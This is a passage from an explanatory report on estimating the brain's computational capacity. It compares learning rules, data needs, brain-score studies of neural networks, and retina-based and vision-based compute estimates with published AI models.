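When the error was shrinking, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful group and relatively weak in the other. When the error was growing, this reversed. The pattern appeared in all six mice. A reward signal that reached every cell equally, as researchers often assume dopamine does, would have affected both groups the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and that Mark Harnett, who led it, considers it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

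This is better evidence for something like backpropagation than any simulation can give, but it has large gaps. The dendritic signals followed how fast the error was changing, while classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also faint. A program that used them to predict whether a trial would succeed was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The inhibitory cells made the neurons less active overall, which might have disrupted learning by itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only help with the task at hand. The chosen neurons controlled the pattern directly, so they resemble the last layer of a network, where assigning credit is easiest.

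Synapses on the same neuron may not follow the same learning rule. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found that synapses on the upper (apical) dendrites of pyramidal cells grew stronger when nearby synapses were active at the same time, while those on the lower (basal) dendrites grew stronger when they were active as the cell itself fired. Preventing the cell from firing weakened learning in the lower dendrites but not in the upper ones.

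### Is the comparison a mistake?

Some researchers think the search for backpropagation in the brain is misguided. Carlsmith quotes the machine-learning researcher David Pfau, who expects people to eventually see it as we now see the luminiferous aether, which physicists once thought carried light. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist, told Carlsmith that it isn't clear to him what it means to claim that the brain is a deep learning system. In *Branching into brains*, Shai and Larkum (2017) described a growing impression that brains and deep networks are intrinsically different.

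Jonas has a point, because "something like backpropagation" can describe almost any rule that reduces errors. Feedback alignment drops the matching weights, prospective configuration reverses the order of learning, and the mouse dendrites follow changes in error. If all of these count as versions of backpropagation, we learn less from finding one of them in the brain than we might expect from the name. A compute estimate can still hold, though, if the rules the brain might plausibly use all need similar amounts of arithmetic.

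### The cost of learning rules

Carlsmith collected rough costs for several rules, mostly from conversations with experts. A static network in this table is one whose weights don't change.

| Learning rule | What determines the change | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | Activity on both sides of the synapse, sometimes with a reward signal | 3 to 5 FLOP per update of a synapse |
| Node perturbation | Whether a random change brought reward | Less than twice a static network |
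| First-order gradient descent, including backpropagation | The slope of the error | About twice a static network |
| Benna-Fusi synapses | Several linked quantities in each synapse, changing at different speeds | Perhaps 2 to 30 times a static network |
| Second-order gradient descent | The slope of the error and its curvature | Far more, and rising steeply with network size |

The figure for backpropagation is based on a backward pass that takes about as much compute as the forward pass. At six FLOP per weight, the backward pass takes twice as much, so the total is three times the compute of a static network rather than twice. This difference is small in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

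Node perturbation takes little compute per step but learns slowly in large networks, and the neuroscientist Blake Richards thought people learn from less data than it would need. Second-order methods learn in fewer steps, but each step can take far more compute. A full description of curvature contains a number for every pair of weights, or 10²⁸ numbers for 10¹⁴ synapses. Christiano found it very implausible that the brain uses such a method.

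Benna and Fusi designed their model synapses in 2016 to let a network learn without losing old memories. If synapses change easily, new experiences overwrite those memories, but if they resist change, the network can't learn. Each synapse therefore links quantities that change quickly to others that change slowly. The amount of compute this adds is very uncertain. When Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such quantities to every synapse of an artificial network in 2018, their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

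Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse is probably enough for learning. Up to 10 FLOP would cover Hebbian rules, short-lived plasticity, or a doubling of the lowest estimates for transmission. The upper value of 100 FLOP covers the most compute-intensive reading of Benna and Fusi, plus a margin. Since he uses the same range for transmitting the spike, counting both would at most double the total.

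Slow forms of learning add little to the compute estimate. Zuo and colleagues found in 2005 that over two weeks, adult mice lost and regrew 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses. If a human brain replaced 5 per cent of its 10¹⁵ synapses in that time, it would replace about 40 million a second. A program could use a million FLOP for each replacement and need only 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

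Energy use supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. By Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses 54 per cent of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If compute were proportional to energy use, adding learning would less than double the compute needed for ordinary signalling alone.

The estimate is much less secure if synapses have to be updated between spikes. Some plasticity depends on differences of a few milliseconds in spike timing. A program can often handle this by storing the time of the last spike and, when the next one arrives, calculating what has happened in between. If it instead had to update every synapse every millisecond, even a Hebbian rule of 3 to 5 FLOP would take 3 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's whole range.

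### If ion channels learn too

All these compute estimates assume that the brain learns mainly by adjusting synapses. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), Kording argues that it probably adjusts ion channels as well. To improve a synapse, a neuron needs some signal about how that synapse affects its firing. The same signal would be just as informative about an ion channel, so the cell could use it for both without using extra resources. Ion channels considerably outnumber synapses, and they also change how synapses combine.

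Kording suggests that a single neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer network that trains itself by backpropagation. This would raise his simple estimate from 10¹⁵ multiplications a second to about 10²⁰. He also thinks that learning takes about as much compute as processing. These views are consistent, because learning would only double the compute needed for processing, which could itself be far above the simple estimate.

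The small Branch-ELM network from earlier doesn't settle this question because it reproduces the output of a simulated cell that never learns, and it might be a poor replacement for one that does. But it allows a rough check on the size of Kording's factor. If all 5,329 of its parameters were trained by gradient descent, using three times the compute needed to run the model, 10¹¹ such neurons would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is far above Carlsmith's range but only about a thirtieth of Kording's high figure.

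The main weakness of Kording's argument is that neurons might not adjust their ion channels usefully even if they could. He says that few neuroscientists study changes in ion channels because present techniques are very bad at measuring them. The lack of evidence therefore counts only slightly against his argument. He offers 10²⁰ as a high-end possibility.

### How much data do people need?

People seem to learn from far less data than artificial networks do. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A child who heard 150 words a minute, roughly the pace of ordinary speech, for twelve hours every day would hear about 790 million words in 20 years, or about a billion tokens. This estimate is deliberately high, since few children hear that much speech, but Llama 3 was still trained on about 15,000 times as many tokens.

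Games show a similar gap. Carlsmith notes that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000.

These comparisons somewhat favour the brain. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player, and a language model learns more languages and more facts than any one person knows. Children also learn from more than words. The optic nerve has roughly a million fibres. If each carries 10 bits a second, one eye sends the brain about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits during 20 years of waking life, some 16 times the raw information in Llama 3's training text. Much of this is repetition, because one moment looks a lot like the next. Children born blind also learn to speak, so sight can't explain most of the difference.

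The brain may use more computation on each word. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would use 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in the time it takes to hear one word at that pace, about 8,000 times what Llama 3 used to train on one token. The real ratio for language is lower because most of the brain is doing other things, but it suggests that a learner can partly make up for scarce data with more computation.

For forecasts, the gap in data can matter more than any uncertainty about synapses. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 10¹⁴ parameters takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP on a billion tokens and 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 15 trillion. A forecaster can't choose between these figures from an estimate of the brain's size alone.

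### Does evolution count as pretraining?

One explanation for the gap is that evolution has, in a sense, already trained a newborn's brain. Patel and colleagues list evolution as the brain's "pre-training", the counterpart of the large datasets that networks need, and give the innate detection of threats as an example. Zador similarly says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019) that he is impressed by what mice can do before they learn anything. He thinks evolution wired in much of what matters for intelligence, and that human learning is a recent addition to foundations that mice already have.

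But the genome is too small to hold the weights of a pretrained network. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The strengths of a human brain's synapses would take up 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 78,000 times as much. Even the weights of the small Llama 3 model take up 16 gigabytes, 21 times the genome's capacity, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

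The worm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. Its 302 neurons allow about 91,000 possible connections. Listing which of them exist takes about 11 kilobytes, and the worm's genome of roughly 100 million letters can store 25 megabytes.

The human genome can still shape a large brain by encoding rules instead of individual connections. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" takes little space and can determine billions of synapses. This is compatible with Zador's view of innate behaviour, since the wiring behind such behaviour may follow from fairly few rules. Detailed knowledge that doesn't follow a simple pattern, such as the vocabulary of a language, has to come from experience.

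However, the genome's size doesn't limit how much computation it took to find that genome. A short answer can require a very long search, as with the prime factors of a large number. So although the genome's small capacity is a good argument against treating it as a set of trained weights, it doesn't show that evolution's contribution took little computation.

The right biological comparison for training compute depends on what evolution supplied. If people learn most of their abilities after birth, the natural comparison is with the brain's compute over one person's upbringing. If the genome carries the equivalent of pretraining, that comparison leaves out most of the relevant compute, and the total should include at least part of the computation in our ancestors' brains and in natural selection. If evolution mainly supplied a good architecture and good learning rules, a single training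 run still corresponds to one upbringing, and evolution corresponds to the research that produced the network's design, including failed experiments whose compute isn't counted in the final training run.

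## How closely do trained networks resemble the brain?

A network and a brain could process information in similar ways even if they learn by different rules. Researchers test this by giving trained networks the same pictures or sentences as animals and people, then comparing the networks' activations with recordings of brain activity. If a network matched a brain region closely enough, the compute it uses might indicate how much is needed to do what the region does.

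### Scoring a network against a brain

Researchers record how strongly each neuron, electrode site or small patch of brain responds to each stimulus. They then run the network on the same stimuli and record the activations in one of its layers. For each recorded site, they use some of the stimuli to fit a linear map that predicts the response as a weighted sum of the activations. Finally, they use the map to predict the responses to the remaining stimuli and calculate the correlation between predictions and recordings.

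The fitting is necessary because nobody knows in advance which units, if any, correspond to which neurons. But it also makes the test easier to pass, since the layer only has to contain the right information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy. The highest correlation a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. For a response made up of a repeatable signal and random noise, averaged over n presentations of each stimulus, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it as:

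ceiling = √(signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance ÷ n))

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single presentation and 0.89 for the average of 16. A model with a correlation of 0.36 on single presentations would then have a normalised score of 0.36 ÷ 0.45 = 0.8.

### From monkey vision to human language

An early success came from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed two macaque monkeys 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects against unrelated backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second. Meanwhile, they recorded from 168 sites in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, and from 128 sites in V4, which provides most of IT's input.

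The researchers tested thousands of small networks on the same images. Networks that sorted the objects into categories better also tended to predict IT responses better, with a correlation of 0.78 among those tuned for sorting. The researchers then built a larger network with four layers, choosing its design by its performance on entirely different objects. They used brain data only to fit the final linear map. The top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below it predicted 51.7 per cent in V4.

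A network might predict IT responses simply because it gets the categories right. To check this, Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical model given every object's category and no other information. It predicted IT responses significantly worse than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4. The network's match to V4 also suggests that its intermediate steps resemble the brain's. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* supports this by comparing V4 with V1, an earlier visual area. In most of the trained networks it examines, V4 responses matched a deeper layer than V1 responses did. In an untrained network, both areas matched the same layer, so the order doesn't come from the layered design alone.

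*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius et al., 2018) combines several sets of recordings and behavioural measurements into one benchmark, so that networks can be compared on many such tests at once. Anyone can submit a model to its online leaderboard.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to language in *The neural architecture of language*. They compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings: brain scans of people reading short passages, signals from electrodes on the brain's surface as people read sentences word by word, and brain scans of people listening to stories. The best model, GPT2-xl, scored close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on the first two and 32 per cent on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher, but success at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, didn't correlate with the scores.

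The ceilings in that study were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories, whereas recordings from IT cortex can reach 0.82. GPT2-xl's near-perfect score on the passages therefore means that it explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The researchers attributed the rest to noise.

Schrimpf and colleagues may have set the ceiling too low, which would make their normalised scores too high. They estimated it by predicting one person's responses from other people's and extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. When Maier and colleagues applied this method to simulated recordings with a known ceiling, the predictions levelled off far below it. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range from the raw correlation to the normalised score, which for GPT2-xl on the passages would be about 0.32 to 1.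 Martin Schrimpf, who led the 2021 study, is a co-author of this criticism.

### Do larger networks match better?

Yamins and colleagues' results suggested that better networks would keep becoming better models of the brain. For vision, this has mostly stopped being true. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and fitted two curves to their scores, where C is training compute in FLOP:

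neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × (C ÷ 10¹³)^−0.16

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × (C ÷ 10¹³)^−0.06

The neural score is the average normalised correlation over four visual areas. The behavioural score measures whether the network confuses the same objects as primates. Increasing C from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ FLOP raises the neural score from 0.35 to 0.44 and the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.47. If the curves held, which Gokce and Schrimpf caution they may not, another thousandfold increase would add 0.18 to the behavioural score but less than 0.03 to the neural score, so the network's mistakes would become more like a primate's with little improvement in how well it models the primate's neurons.

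Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that networks predicted IT responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, rose to about 70 per cent. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on a version of the test, predicted IT responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

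Linsley and colleagues also mapped which parts of each image people considered important for recognising the object. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other features, including backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same features as people, the match with IT improved. The decline may therefore come from how engineers train their best networks rather than from a limit on what artificial networks can do. Training might also explain why Gokce and Schrimpf saw a plateau instead, since they used the same few training datasets throughout, while Linsley and colleagues compared published networks with very different training.

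The evidence on language is more mixed. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, compared 23 models and found that larger models and models trained on more text were more similar to the brain. But *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compared six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families, with brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*. The larger models, with 13 to 14 billion parameters, did not consistently match the scans better than the smaller ones, with about 7 billion. Because the larger models were only about twice the size, this test could easily have missed a slow improvement.

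How closely a network resembles the brain also depends on what researchers measure. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) examined whether successive layers of a model match successive moments in the brain's response to a word. Among eight models trained on the same amount of data, this match emerged as model size increased. In another model, it became stronger when the model was given more of the preceding text.

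Networks trained directly to predict brain activity can also improve with size. In *OmniMouse* (2026), networks trained on 323 recording sessions in mice kept improving up to 80 million parameters, the largest size reported. In *BrainVista* (2026), which forecasts human brain scans, moving from a small to a medium network raised the correlation between predicted and actual activity one step ahead from 0.542 to 0.560. A large network raised it only to 0.564 and took more than twice as much computing time as the medium one. These results show how much predictable structure a large network can find in the recordings, but they are weak evidence that a network trained on pictures or text works like a brain.

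### What else could explain a high score?

A network can predict a brain response just because both vary with some third factor. For example, brain activity may drift over the course of a sentence, and a language model's activations also contain information about a word's position. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) tested such explanations for GPT2-XL, the model that did best in 2021. Three simple features could also account for most of the variance it predicted: the length of the sentence, its position in the passage, and a fixed list of numbers for each word that doesn't depend on the surrounding text.

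Context may still explain part of the match between language models and the brain. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) concluded that neither predicting the next word nor information about individual words fully accounts for the match. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also concluded that context matters, but found that how unexpected a word is to the model couldn't explain why some layers predict brain activity better than others. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests another explanation for the match, that models trained to predict words discover generally useful features of language. The brain could use the same features without learning them by predicting words.

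Two recent preprints used stricter controls on the same three sets of recordings. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared language models with several controls, including random features with the same number of dimensions and the models' own features shifted in time. The models beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of those did they also beat the best control. The method did detect real signals, such as the similarity between two recordings of the same brain.

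Jia's test is very strict, though. One control swaps the labels of a model's layers. If neighbouring layers predict the brain about equally well, this control can score almost as highly as the real model even when the match is genuine. Random features also often scored higher than the real model, which is harder to dismiss, but few independent recordings remained in the final comparisons. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), 67 of 432 results held up against matched controls, all from two of the three datasets. The average improvement over a simple baseline was indistinguishable from zero in every dataset.

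*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for the defenders. It describes models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models became worse at language tasks, especially those that depend on grammar and meaning, and the study concludes that models need alignment with the brain to be competent at language. It seems at least as likely that the training removed information about the text that the brain uses and the language tasks require. Using the same information would still be a real similarity between brains and language models, but two systems can do that with very different amounts of arithmetic.

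### Equal scores, unequal compute

If we used Gokce and Schrimpf's curve to estimate training compute from a brain score, a vision network with a neural score of 0.45 ± 0.02 could have used anywhere between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of about 23,000. Runtime compute would vary less, because they estimate that extra training compute is best used mostly for more data, with model size growing only as C^0.3, where C is training compute. Even so, the networks at the two ends of the range would differ about 20-fold in size.

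The calculation can't estimate the compute needed to match the brain itself. A perfect copy of a brain region would score 1, but the curve never rises above 0.48, however much compute we put into the formula. We can't tell whether closing that gap would require more compute, different training data, or a different design using the same compute or less.

Other comparisons gave similar results. The different designs that Gokce and Schrimpf tested converged on similar scores once they had enough training. Among the more accurate networks that Linsley and colleagues studied, neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers explained which ones matched IT better. Scores can also differ when compute is equal. Before training, with random weights, GPT2-xl averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling across the three language datasets. It can't produce a sensible sentence in that state, but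 it performs exactly as many FLOP per word as it does after training.

A network could still provide an upper limit on the compute needed. If it does everything a brain region does, its compute is enough for that region's work, whether or not its activations resemble the region's. Yamins and colleagues' network recognised objects about as well as a classifier using the recorded IT neurons. Its pattern of similarities between images also matched that of IT as a whole nearly up to the noise ceiling, which led them to suggest that much of the variance they failed to predict at single sites doesn't matter for recognising objects. But the upper limit depends on the network's performance, and IT may do things that the test didn't include. A high brain score alone therefore doesn't justify choosing a vision network to scale up to the whole brain when estimating FLOP/s.

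### Loops in place of layers

The monkey's pathway for recognising objects has only a few main areas, while ResNet-152, one of the networks Gokce and Schrimpf trained, has 152 layers. Recurrence may explain part of the difference. Connections in the monkey's pathway loop back, so the same neurons can process a stimulus several times, whereas in most vision networks the signal passes through each layer once.

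If a brain area with a million connections processes an image in ten passes, it requires 20 million FLOP, at two FLOP per connection per pass. A network without loops could do the same calculation with ten copies of the area, one after another. It would still need 20 million FLOP, but it would have ten million weights instead of one million, and ten units for every neuron.

Recurrence distorts comparisons of size more than estimates of runtime compute. Counting spikes at synapses already includes every pass a signal makes through the same neurons. But if a brain area makes ten passes, matching its neurons with units, or its synapses with parameters, would make it look ten times smaller than a network that does the same work with separate units and parameters for each pass.

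There is some evidence that loops help networks resemble the brain. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, a network with feedback connections, trained to predict its next visual input, reproduced properties of several visual areas and matched neurons' responses better than models based on other principles. In Gokce and Schrimpf's tests, recurrent networks had an advantage when training data were scarce, but this advantage shrank as the data increased. We would expect this if extra layers can replace loops but need more examples to learn the same thing.

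### One weight in many places

Most of the vision networks discussed so far use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. Take an image of 4 × 4 pixels whose left half is dark (0) and right half is bright (1), and a filter of 2 × 2 weights with −1 on the left and 1 on the right:

dark half: (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0

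across the edge: (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2

bright half: (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 0

The filter fits into the image in nine positions, three across and three down, and each row of outputs is 0, 2, 0. The 2s mark the edge, which the filter detects with only four weights. It uses each weight once per position, for 36 multiplications.

A convolutional network can detect the same edge at nine positions by reusing four parameters. A brain can't reuse synapses this way, so it would need nine neurons with four synapses each. The network's four parameters therefore correspond to 36 synapses, although both systems do the same 36 multiplications.

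The gap is much wider in a larger layer. The table shows a layer with 56 × 56 positions, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, ignoring small differences at the image's borders.

| Wiring | Weights | FLOP per image | Uses of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 36,864 | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 3,136 |
| Same connections, each with its own weight | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Every input connected to every output | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ | 8.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |

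The layer in the second row most closely resembles a visual area, where each neuron receives input from a limited part of the image through its own synapses. It needs as many FLOP as the convolution but 3,136 times as many weights. Comparing the number of synapses in such an area with the number of parameters in a convolutional network would therefore make the brain seem thousands of times larger, even though the two do equal amounts of arithmetic.

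The rule of two FLOP per parameter fails for the same reason. For the convolution in the table, it gives about 74,000 FLOP instead of 231 million. Gokce and Schrimpf found that the related rule for training, six FLOP per parameter per example, also didn't hold across their networks, so they had to fit a new relationship between size, data and compute.

Sharing weights also affects learning. Each weight in the convolution is used at 3,136 positions, so it can learn from all of them in every image. If synapses in the brain learn separately, each can learn only from what appears in its own part of the visual field. A convolutional network may therefore need fewer images than a brain-like network with the same connections, which makes it harder to estimate how much training data the brain needs from how much a convolutional network needs.

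### Attention and mixture of experts

In a language model, attention breaks the link between parameters and compute in another way. To process a new token, each attention layer compares it with every earlier token in the text and then forms a weighted average of information from them. For a layer that represents each token by d numbers, the comparison and the average each take about 2d FLOP per earlier token. With L such layers and n earlier tokens, the total for one new token is:

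attention FLOP = 4 × n × d × L

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Using all its weights once takes 16 billion FLOP. Attention adds about half a million FLOP for each earlier token, or roughly half a billion FLOP after 1,000 tokens. After about 30,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as the weights, so the model's runtime compute has doubled while its parameter count has stayed the same.

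A synapse count doesn't determine the brain's equivalent of n. The model stores a separate record of every earlier token and processes all of them for each new one, while a listener may remember only the gist of what someone said an hour ago. If the brain stores the past in a more compressed form, it may avoid most of this arithmetic, but we can't say how much without knowing how its memory works.

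Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them each time. For example, a model might have 64 experts with 1 billion parameters each and another 4 billion parameters that it always uses. If the router selects two experts, the model uses 6 billion of its 68 billion parameters and needs about 12 billion FLOP per token. A dense model of the same size would need 136 billion.

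Most of the brain's connections are also idle at any given moment. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, a synapse receives a spike in roughly 1 to 10 per cent of 100-millisecond intervals, while the model in the example uses about 9 per cent of its parameters for each token. The resemblance is loose, because a router switches whole blocks of parameters on and off, while neurons fire individually. A forecaster could compare the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses with either the total number of parameters in such a model or the number it uses for each token. The total is the better match for what the synapses store, and the number in use is the better guide to runtime compute.

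## Do other ways of estimating brain compute give similar figures?

Some estimates of brain compute start from a machine that does part of the brain's work, from the energy the brain uses, or from the amount of information the brain moves, instead of matching neurons with units. If they gave similar figures, we would have more reason to trust the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that comes from counting spikes and synapses.

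Carlsmith calls the first approach the functional method. It takes a machine that does the job of one brain region and scales up its compute:

brain FLOP/s = machine's FLOP/s ÷ region's share of the brain

Scaling up from the compute of a machine that does the job of one brain region avoids having to decide how many operations a spike is equivalent to. But the estimate only holds if the machine does everything the region does, and if the rest of the brain needs about as much compute for its size as the region does.

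### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec published the best-known estimate of this kind in 1988. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, processes images before it sends them to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre carries information about edges and motion in one patch of the visual field. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. People stop seeing separate images at about ten frames a second, so he allowed ten detections a second for each fibre:

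10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain about 75,000 times heavier. He rounded this to 100,000 and estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

The result depends on what we scale by. Rahul Sarpeshkar gives the retina's mass as 0.4 grams, which would reduce Moravec's figure to about 4 × 10¹². Scaling by neuron count gives 10¹² to 10¹³, depending on whether we include the retina's light-sensitive cells. Moravec defended scaling by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg replied that the retina and the brain are too different in structure to compare by volume, and preferred neuron count.

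The 10⁹ figure is also incomplete, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't occur, and adapt to different light levels.

### Networks that imitate the retina

More recent models are built to reproduce the retina's actual output. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict how a salamander's ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, respond to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at above 0.7, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the cells themselves.

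This network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell. Most of the arithmetic is in the first layer, which all the cells share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. For the retina's million cells, Carlsmith gets 10¹³ FLOP/s. A separate network for each cell would need 2 × 10¹⁶, and he is unsure how much of the network the cells could share in a full-sized version. Batty and colleagues trained a different network on primate cells in 2017. It needs about 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell if each cell has its own copy, or 10¹⁴ for the retina.

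| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the two networks' 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The choice of scaling changes the answer by up to a factor of 1,000, and the choice of retina model by up to 100,000. Moravec's figure is probably too low, since it leaves out some of what the retina does. But it would be surprising if the missing functions took 10,000 times as much compute as detecting edges and motion, and Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. The networks' task is also harder than doing the retina's job, because they have to predict how individual cells respond. Much of their arithmetic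 may reflect how researchers built them, as with the deep network that imitated a single cortical neuron.

The retina also provides a check on the mapping that needs no scaling. Sarpeshkar counted one multiplication for each of the retina's roughly 10⁹ synapses, 12 times a second, which gives about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That is ten times Moravec's figure but 1,000 to 10,000 times less than the two networks would use, so the mapping is compatible with the retina's known tasks but not with the networks' compute.

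Scaling up from the retina could overestimate or underestimate the compute of the whole brain. The retina has fewer feedback loops than the cortex and probably changes less with experience, so the cortex might need more compute per neuron. Moravec argued instead that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

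### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also applies the method to the visual cortex, using the image classifier EfficientNet-B2. The correct label is among its top five for about 95 per cent of images in a standard test, which is roughly human accuracy. Classifying each image takes 10⁹ FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

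To scale this up, he needs two more numbers. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that a person uses to recognise objects. The other is how much more compute a classifier would need to match people at this in every respect. He estimates that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, which produces the ranges in the last column.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Extra compute needed | FLOP/s for the brain |
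|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The middle row, for example, multiplies 10¹⁰ by 100 and divides by between 0.0001 and 0.001.

Both numbers are guesses. The factor of 10 allows for the eye's higher resolution, and the factor of 100 is roughly the extra compute used by a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he more or less invented the factor of 1,000. The choice of task matters too, since EfficientDet-D7, a network that also locates each object, uses 300 times as much compute per image as EfficientNet-B2.

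The share may not even have a true value. In mice, neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. When Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in monkey V1, what the animal saw explained more than 15 per cent of the variance in only about half of them. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. It isn't clear that the question has an answer, even one as loose as "at least a millionth".

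He still considers this some evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low. To get an estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, we would have to assume that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the compute needed to replace 1 per cent of V1.

### Speech and translation

Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher, made similar comparisons for language in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe speech about as accurately as people, using roughly 10⁹ FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that the same task occupies more than 0.1 per cent of the brain:

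10⁹ ÷ 0.001 = 10¹² FLOP/s

Google's translation system needed about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. If translation occupies 1 per cent of the brain, the figure for the whole brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s. AI Impacts quotes Drexler's conclusion that machines with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". That is 100 times the whole-brain figure from translation and 1,000 times the one from speech.

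*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) uses the same reasoning to argue against a much higher estimate. The physicist Lawrence Krauss had claimed that a computer as capable as the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts of power. Sandberg calculates that 10 terawatts could power about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second on typical computers, or up to 10²² FLOP/s on efficient graphics chips. If the brain needed 10²² FLOP/s, a speech-recognition chip would be doing only about a hundred-billionth of the brain's work, which Sandberg thinks is far too small a share for speech recognition.

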